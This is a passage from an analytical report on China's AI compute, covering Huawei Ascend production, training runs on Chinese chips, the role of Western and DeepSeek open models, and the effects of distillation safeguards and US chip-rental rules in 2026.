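- *Chips by location.* Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including chips China made. That is a ratio of about 7.
- *Compute at each side's disposal.* 80,000 Hours gives 16.
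- *New chips in 2026.* Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 25 times as much compute as Huawei.
- *All production.* 80,000 Hours says that the US makes about 50 times as much AI compute as China.

Anthropic cites a study that puts the ratio at 11 if Washington tightens its rules. 80,000 Hours gives a higher ratio for today, even though stricter rules should raise it, so the two studies must be counting differently.

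The first two ratios matter for a lab that wants to keep up with OpenAI. The last two show how Chinese labs would compare with American ones if they had only Chinese chips. None of the ratios shows whether a lab could have trained a model as good as Llama, because that took a fixed amount of compute, regardless of how much American labs had.

Money partly explains the gap. Brookings notes that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent around $80 billion in 2025 alone. Liang Wenfeng said money wasn't DeepSeek's problem, but a hedge fund backed DeepSeek, and most start-ups had no such backing.

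### Huawei's chips and what is inside them

Huawei's Ascend processors make up more than three-quarters of the Chinese-designed row in the table. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, written for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) count 507,000 units in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. But in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) cite reports of 200,000 units in 2024 and a target of 400,000 for 2025.

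If the higher count is right, foreign parts explain much of it. An AI chip combines one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained over 2.9 million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in violation of export controls. The Ascend 910B uses one die and the newer 910C uses two, so all the chips Huawei shipped in those two years needed roughly two million dies. Most of the memory came from Samsung. China bought 13 million stacks, seven million of them in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the December 2024 memory rule. The 13 million stacks were enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. A teardown that Epoch cites found TSMC dies and Korean memory in the 910C.

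Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that Huawei's output would fall in 2026, once the foreign memory ran out, because Chinese factories could make enough high-bandwidth memory for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips. Epoch now estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, but that only about 240,000 of them will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The forecast was therefore nearly right about the memory but wrong about total output. Huawei got around the shortage by giving half of its new chips slower memory, probably from a Chinese supplier. Epoch thinks Huawei designed this version, the 950PR, for processing users' prompts, because that stage of running a model depends less on fast memory.

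Output figures don't support a Huawei executive's 2025 claim, reported in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 production at 880,000 H100-equivalents, against Nvidia's 23 million. An article arguing for keeping the controls, published by the American think tank CFR, assumes Huawei will make a more generous two million chips and still puts their total computing power at about 4% of Nvidia's. Epoch's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the company's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

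### What Chinese developers have trained on Chinese chips

Developers can use a chip to train a model or to run it, and press reports don't always make clear which use they mean. When a company runs a finished model, it can put separate copies on separate groups of chips, and the speed often depends on memory. In pretraining, the whole cluster works on one model. The chips have to exchange results after each step, so one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others.

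Huawei's Ascend chips are much better suited to running models than to training them. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five Ascends in running a model and eight to ten in pretraining. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that China might need 300,000 Ascend 910Cs to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, which calculate nearly as fast as the GB300. This suggests that the gap on paper is only about three to one, so in pretraining an Ascend performs at about a third of the level its specifications imply. If the same were true of every Chinese chip, the 904,000 H100-equivalents in the table would shrink to about 300,000, a quarter of the compute physically in China instead of half.

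Most Chinese developers have trained on American chips. Blablová and Rahman found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 used Western hardware. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) counts only two notable, exclusively Chinese models trained on Chinese chips.

**Huawei.** Blablová and Rahman say the first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware was Spark 3.5, released by the speech-recognition company iFlytek in January 2024. That overlooks PanGu-α, which Huawei had trained on its own processors almost three years earlier, unless they count only chips that were also manufactured in China. Huawei has kept training PanGu models on its own chips. It reported training one of them, Pangu Ultra, on about 6,000 Ascend chips and getting 30% of their theoretical speed. These figures are self-reported, but few people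 doubt that Huawei trains on its own chips. However, the runs were small. Blablová and Rahman note that all those Huawei had disclosed by mid-2025 used several thousand chips, while the largest American clusters had hundreds of thousands.

**Zhipu.** The team behind GLM-130B used Nvidia A100s. In January 2026 Zhipu said it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Huawei chips. Zhipu is the only source for that claim, and training an image generator is a much easier test of the chips than training a frontier language model. The following month Zhipu released GLM-5, a language model, and named Chinese chips as hardware for running it.

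DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia H800s. Patel and colleagues reported that it then lost time on its next model by trying to use Huawei chips. When V4 appeared in April 2026, DeepSeek said it had optimized the model for Huawei's Ascend chips, and there were reports that these chips had done some of the training. Neither company said which part. The reports could be true even if Huawei chips did no pretraining, because reinforcement learning consists mostly of running the model, which suits Ascend chips. Cunningham concludes that nobody has established that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on Huawei chips. According to Anthropic, US officials say DeepSeek used banned American chips. TechNode (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models and has no current plans to train on them.

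The best candidate for a large training run on only Chinese chips is LongCat 2.0, which the food-delivery company Meituan said in June 2026 it had trained on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. The model has 1.6 trillion weights but uses about 48 billion for each token, and was trained on about 35 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this took about 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Meituan didn't name the chip but said it had less memory than an H800, which rules out Huawei's newer models and suggests something like the 910B. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 of these would need about 33 days at the efficiency Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra, so the claim is feasible.

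Nobody outside Meituan can verify its account of the LongCat training run, and the company hasn't disclosed how long the run took or how often it failed. If the chips were 910Bs, some of their dies may have come from TSMC. LongCat performs at about the level of Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The run is decent evidence that a Chinese company could do a very large run on Chinese-designed chips by 2026, but it doesn't show that anyone has trained a model near the frontier on them.

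### What the people running the labs say

Chinese lab leaders mostly describe compute as scarce. According to a transcript leaked in July 2026, Liang Wenfeng told investors in a private meeting that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent chips. Cunningham thinks that ratio is fair for running models, but that the Huawei chips are worth far less than that for pretraining. He estimates that the 16,000 accelerators could plausibly handle DeepSeek's existing traffic and much of its post-training. If DeepSeek really gets 160,000 of Huawei's newest accelerator, the 950DT, it would take about half of those Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, leaving little for anyone else.

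At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that the gap with American models might be widening, despite the excitement about Chinese open models. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less. He explained that OpenAI could devote a great deal of compute to research, whereas serving customers used up most of Alibaba's. Anthropic quotes unnamed executives who say much the same, including one who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge".

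The complaints about a compute shortage fit what the companies do. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers at one point in 2026 because it lacked compute, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*. The people complaining do have an interest in claiming a shortage, since it excuses a lab for being behind and supports a request for more chips from Washington or Beijing. But a company wouldn't turn away paying customers to make a point about export policy.

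Lin's remark is probably the most useful, because it shows which stage of development the shortage affects most. A lab with a popular product can nearly always find chips for one final training run, but it has trouble finding them for the hundreds of experiments before it. A published recipe can shorten that experimental stage.

### Enough for which models, and in which years

In 2023 Chinese labs had a fair amount of compute, but almost none of it came from Chinese-made chips. Chinese companies had legally bought about 217,000 H100-equivalents by the end of that year, while Huawei didn't begin producing the 910B and 910C until early 2024, according to ChinaTalk. So domestic compute did not make LLaMA and Llama 2 marginal in 2023, when those models mattered most.

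Some Chinese labs had enough compute of their own. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the October 2022 controls. Meta's pretraining of the largest Llama 2 used 1.7 million chip-hours, which would have taken a week on that cluster, so DeepSeek could have done about fifty such runs in a year. A shortage of chips therefore did not make it need Meta's weights. The Tsinghua team had 768 A100s for 60 days, or about 1.1 million chip-hours, less than two-thirds of one such run. Meta's weights gave teams like that, and the many with even fewer chips, a model that took more compute to train than they had.

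National totals can be misleading. ChinaTalk estimates that 116,000 H800s reached China, enough to complete DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about a day if all of them had been used for it. But many companies owned these chips and were probably using most of them for other work.

The timing also weakens the argument that export controls made the releases so valuable. Chinese companies could buy the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100, until October 2023, eight months after LLaMA and three after Llama 2. A start-up that couldn't get enough chips that year mainly lacked money or a place in the queue, as a start-up in Paris might have. The controls became a severe constraint when only the H20 remained, with 15% of an H100's computing speed, and by then the leading Chinese labs were already training models at Llama's level themselves. In 2024 and 2025 they still had enough compute to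 match any open Western model, as V3 showed, but increasingly not enough to keep up with closed ones. They made up part of the difference by renting compute and smuggling chips, which only companies with money and connections could do on a large scale.

Training a frontier model on Chinese chips begins to look possible in 2026, for one or two labs. Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3's final run took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, fewer than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B two years earlier, though he had to guess how much text Moonshot trained on. On 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, such a run would take about 49 days, or from 33 to 146 depending on failures and efficiency. The final run may use a fifth or less of the compute needed to develop a new model, so the lab would have to keep 50,000 to 100,000 of these chips for most of a year. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 320,000 in 2026, and DeepSeek wants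 half of them to run its models for users.

The chips' origin doesn't affect how long Chinese labs would have been delayed without the releases. If Meta had published nothing, DeepSeek would still have owned its A100s and H800s, and Alibaba could still have rented chips in Malaysia. So for the leading labs, the third premise of the case that releases made little difference mostly holds, at least for models at Llama's level. But because the chips were American, this premise can't support the broader claim that China would have come this far without American help.

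## What happened when Western open models fell behind

In early 2023, almost any Chinese lab could download a Western model better than its own, but by the second half of 2025 the leading Chinese labs no longer could. If they had needed a steady supply of new Western weights to stay close to the frontier, they should have started falling further behind around then. This is the closest thing to an experiment on the question, although several other things changed in the same months.

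### When the lead changed hands

Western open models lost their lead gradually. 01.AI's Yi-34B, released in November 2023, scores 117.4 on Epoch AI's index and Llama 2 70B scores 113.1, though the margins of error overlap. Meta retook the lead in July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, and DeepSeek-V3 passed it that December. Meta's next generation, Llama 4, came out in April 2025. Cloutier and colleagues mention it in one sentence, blaming its Maverick version for squashing the momentum that DeepSeek's R1 had given open models.

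OpenAI's return to open weights in August 2025 didn't restore the Western lead. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained the larger gpt-oss model with 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, about as many as Alibaba had used for Qwen3 (4.8 × 10²⁴), which scored higher. The same month, eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles* placed Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 among the world's top open models. Developers were also starting to build on Chinese models instead of Llama, as Cursor later did with Kimi K2.5.

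In April 2026, CNN's *China's AI upstart DeepSeek drops new model* (Liu, 2026) described Chinese firms as "undeniably dominating open systems". That month Meta released a new flagship, Muse Spark, which Epoch lists as available only through an online service.

Muse Spark gives a rough idea of what Chinese labs lost when Meta kept its best model private. It scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, published twelve days later, scored 151.6. The margins of error on both scores are wider than the 3.5-point difference between them. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the difference equals about three months of progress. Muse Spark's weights might therefore have moved the best Chinese lab forward by a few months at most, not counting anything it could have learned from a detailed report.

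### Whether the lag grew

On Epoch's index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 through 2025. For the first five months of 2026, Epoch compared open-weight models with closed ones instead. The best open-weight models in those months were Chinese, so the two comparisons measure nearly the same gap.

Epoch AI's headline lag for 2026 is four months, but it comes from a lenient test. Epoch recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results and counts an open model as caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's main score has to be higher, the average lag is six months. The average gap of 8 points works out to about seven months at 14 points a year. The six-month figure is the fairest comparison with the older seven-month one, since both compare main scores. On that basis, the lag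 stayed about the same or shrank slightly.

One Epoch result does suggest that open models may have lost a little ground without the Western contribution. They trailed closed models by three months on average from January 2023 to October 2025, when many of the best open models were Western, and by four months in 2026. But a one-month change is small, given that the lag in the Chinese series has varied from four months to 14.

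Another way to look for a change is to count the months a rival took to catch up with a leading American model. The table combines the catch-up times that Cloutier and colleagues report with some calculated from the scores and dates in Epoch's data. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the count starts in March 2023, when OpenAI began selling access to the model.

| American model | Released | Model that caught up | Months | Benchmarks |
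|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B | 17 | SemiAnalysis |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | A Chinese model, May 2024 | 14 | Epoch |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 | SemiAnalysis |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 | Epoch |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | 8.4 | Epoch |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 | SemiAnalysis |
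| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | GLM-5.2 | 6.0 | SemiAnalysis |

SemiAnalysis and Epoch use different benchmarks, so only the trend within each set of figures is of much use. In both sets, the time needed to catch up has fallen. In SemiAnalysis's figures, Meta caught up in 2024 after about 17 months, and Chinese labs have done so since then in five to nine months.

The halving may overstate how far open models caught up. Cloutier and colleagues defined the eras in hindsight and timed how long open models took to match the first strong closed model of each era. By then the closed labs had usually released newer models. Their average time between releases had also fallen, from 120 days in the reasoning era to 51 days in the current one. DeepSeek's 8.5-month lag therefore spanned about two American releases, while Moonshot's 4.8-month lag spanned about three.

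The bigger worry is that public benchmarks overstate how good Chinese models are. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found them four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. If this bias has been constant, the lag is longer than it looks but the trend is unaffected. If the bias has grown because Chinese labs now train more closely towards public tests, some of the apparent catching up is false. Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their own benchmarks, on which Kimi K3 may score higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 even though they still prefer Fable for daily work.

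Even with these doubts, there is little sign that the lag grew by more than a month or so after Western open models fell behind. The leading Chinese labs evidently did not need new Western weights in 2025 and 2026.

### What else changed at the same time

The earlier releases may still have been important despite this result. Suppose LLaMA saved a lab six months in 2023 by sparing it failed experiments. In 2026 the lab would still be six months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, because its engineers don't forget what they learned. Its lag behind the frontier wouldn't jump when Meta stopped publishing its best models, unless the lab needed a new Western model every year.

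Chinese labs also had help from distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic traced suspicious exchanges with Claude to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and in September it reported more than ten times as many exchanges, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Distillation could therefore have hidden any loss to Chinese labs from the decline of Western open models. MiniMax also moved quickly, redirecting nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*.

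Computing power grew too. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* uses Epoch's data to estimate that data centres in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. China can't legally import those chips, so the labs must have rented or smuggled them. A lab that lost a useful free model but gained a large rented cluster might stay the same distance behind the frontier.

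### DeepSeek as a shared base

Chinese labs had also gained a domestic replacement for Llama. The strongest version of this claim is in AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, a newsletter post written after a week of conversations in Beijing around the Spring Festival of 2026. People told the author that DeepSeek supplies a base model near the frontier and that the other labs close the remaining gap through post-training. A person at a frontier lab said that Kimi K2.5's "fundamental infrastructure" was built on DeepSeek-V3 and that GLM-5 was built on V3.2. Another said people in their organization believed that months of experiments could produce worse results than waiting for DeepSeek's next release.

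The same people explained how the labs did the post-training cheaply. An American lab might pay around $10 million for a set of expertly labelled examples, with exclusive access for one or two months. After that, a Chinese lab could allegedly buy part of the same set for $1 million to $2 million. On this account, Chinese labs are "months behind" partly because they have to wait for exclusive contracts to expire.

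All of this comes from unnamed people, and the author presents the examples about Kimi and GLM as "claims, not verified". She also gives evidence against them. According to Nvidia's description of K2.5, Moonshot made it by training its own K2 base model on roughly 15 trillion more tokens. Epoch AI's compute estimates are consistent with this, at 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations for K2, 5.8 × 10²⁴ for K2.5 and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3. By these estimates, K2 took almost as much compute as V3, which would be unlikely if Moonshot had started from V3's weights.

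"Built on DeepSeek" therefore seems ambiguous in the same way as "built on Llama" was in 2024. It probably means that Moonshot and Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's designs and methods but did their own pretraining. Alibaba did something similar with Qwen3. Finansavisen's *Financial Times* (2025), a Norwegian summary of the newspaper's reporting, cites the Berkeley researcher Ritwik Gupta as saying that Qwen3 had adopted DeepSeek's core ideas, including its training algorithm for reasoning, and made them more efficient.

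DeepSeek's troubles provide a rough test of how much other labs relied on it. Between V3 in December 2024 and V4 in April 2026, it released only updates to V3 and models derived from V3. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* relays Chinese reports of a serious training failure in mid-2025, a difficult move from Nvidia to Huawei chips and the loss of core researchers. Labs that were waiting for DeepSeek's next base model should have stalled, but Moonshot's models rose from 140.6 on Epoch's index in July 2025 to 151.6 in April 2026, almost exactly the frontier's pace of 14 points a year.

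DeepSeek's role matters to the question in two ways. First, Chinese labs stopped needing Western open models but kept using open ones, so their progress in 2025 and 2026 shows how they did without new Western weights, not how they would have done with no open models at all. Second, DeepSeek's early history is more important because other labs later copied its designs. If LLaMA saved DeepSeek two months in 2023, those labs may have gained some of that time too, even if they never looked at LLaMA.

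### The restrictions of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, American companies and the US government made two other inputs scarcer, which allows a second, much less complete test.

The American labs acted against distillation first. On 12 October Anthropic announced that new safeguards had reduced the reasoning distillers could extract from Claude by 90% to 99% (*New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Reuters via The Straits Times). The figure comes from Anthropic's internal evaluations. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the company doesn't know how long the safeguards will remain effective. ChinaTalk cites a similar claim from OpenAI that its own testers, who used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts, now succeed in under 1%.

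Hiding the reasoning still leaves a lot visible. As ChinaTalk explains, a developer who uses Claude for programming sees the code it writes and the tools it calls, and a lab can run that code and train on what works. Distillation also continued after Anthropic's announcement. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* carries a Reuters summary of a report by The Information, whose sources claimed direct knowledge. They said DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash update of 17 October and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had relied heavily on Astra's outputs. OpenAI had released Astra in early September, so DeepSeek had about six weeks to use it.

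Chips abroad became harder for Chinese companies to rent. Nvidia told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services had to go to non-Chinese customers, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. The instruction was verbal and didn't affect existing leases, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it. Then, on 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule, effective three days later, that requires suppliers to have a licence to provide chips to data centres outside the US that rent Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also require licences, with exceptions for American companies.

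ChinaTalk's article on remote access estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of Chinese compute, down from its April estimate of more than a third. They make up about a third of the compute in clusters large enough for frontier training. In its model, each 10% of rented compute that the rule stops delays the growth of Chinese frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028, so stopping half would delay it by a little over five months. ChinaTalk expects a smaller delay in model quality because the labs can still learn from American models.

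The effect also depends on enforcement. The rule exempts chips that companies use only for recommending content, which could become a large loophole for ByteDance. It also doesn't yet cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States.

### Where the reports of delay come from

The most detailed report is a Reuters article from late November, published by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. It relies on anonymous sources, two of whom said that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month but hadn't. One said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and that the new chip rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

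The chip rule is very unlikely to have caused the missed November date, because it had been in force for only days and companies already renting out the chips have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get licences. Safeguards against distillation are a more plausible cause, but they may not be the main one. GLM-5.5 is designed to have about three trillion weights, four times as many as the 750-billion-weight base model of GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released in late November. With a model that much larger, a lab could easily miss a deadline for ordinary reasons.

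A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. That could delay Kimi K4 until around the middle of 2027. A second person, described only as familiar with the matter, said that safeguards against distillation had already slowed Moonshot down and that it had begun to distill Google's and Meta's models instead. A Chinese lab was therefore apparently still learning from Meta three years after Llama 2, now by querying its models.

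*Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, a Bloomberg story in The Business Times, reports that Asian data centres were trying to sell spare capacity to American customers, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 had fallen 7% since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. Both claims come from Ronit Jain, whose start-up is building an exchange for computing power. He also said that prices began to fall during October, before the rule, so the rule can't explain the whole decline.

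The estimate that the lag could grow to nine months has the weakest source, because Tom's Hardware doesn't name anyone who made it. The article also cites an Epoch report for a gap of six to seven months in "intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. That figure seems to come from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which covers only hacking skills. Nobody appears to have measured a nine-month lag in general ability, but it is a reasonable guess about what may happen, and ChinaTalk's and Reuters' accounts make some widening likely.

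If the lag grows to nine months, that will be some evidence of how much rented chips and closed models' answers help Chinese labs. It will show almost nothing about open weights, because neither the safeguards nor the rule changed which weights Chinese labs can download. Analysts will struggle to separate the effects of the safeguards and the rule, since both took hold within about six weeks. Comparing labs might help, because Moonshot depends on both rented chips and distillation, while a lab that owns its chips but has relied on Claude's answers would lose only the answers.

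Too little time has passed for any of this to appear in the measured lag. Reuters published its article about a week after the chip rule took effect and less than seven weeks after Anthropic described its safeguards. The models Chinese labs released that autumn came mostly from work they had done under the old conditions. GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 will probably be the first flagships fully affected by the new conditions, and neither is likely before 2027.
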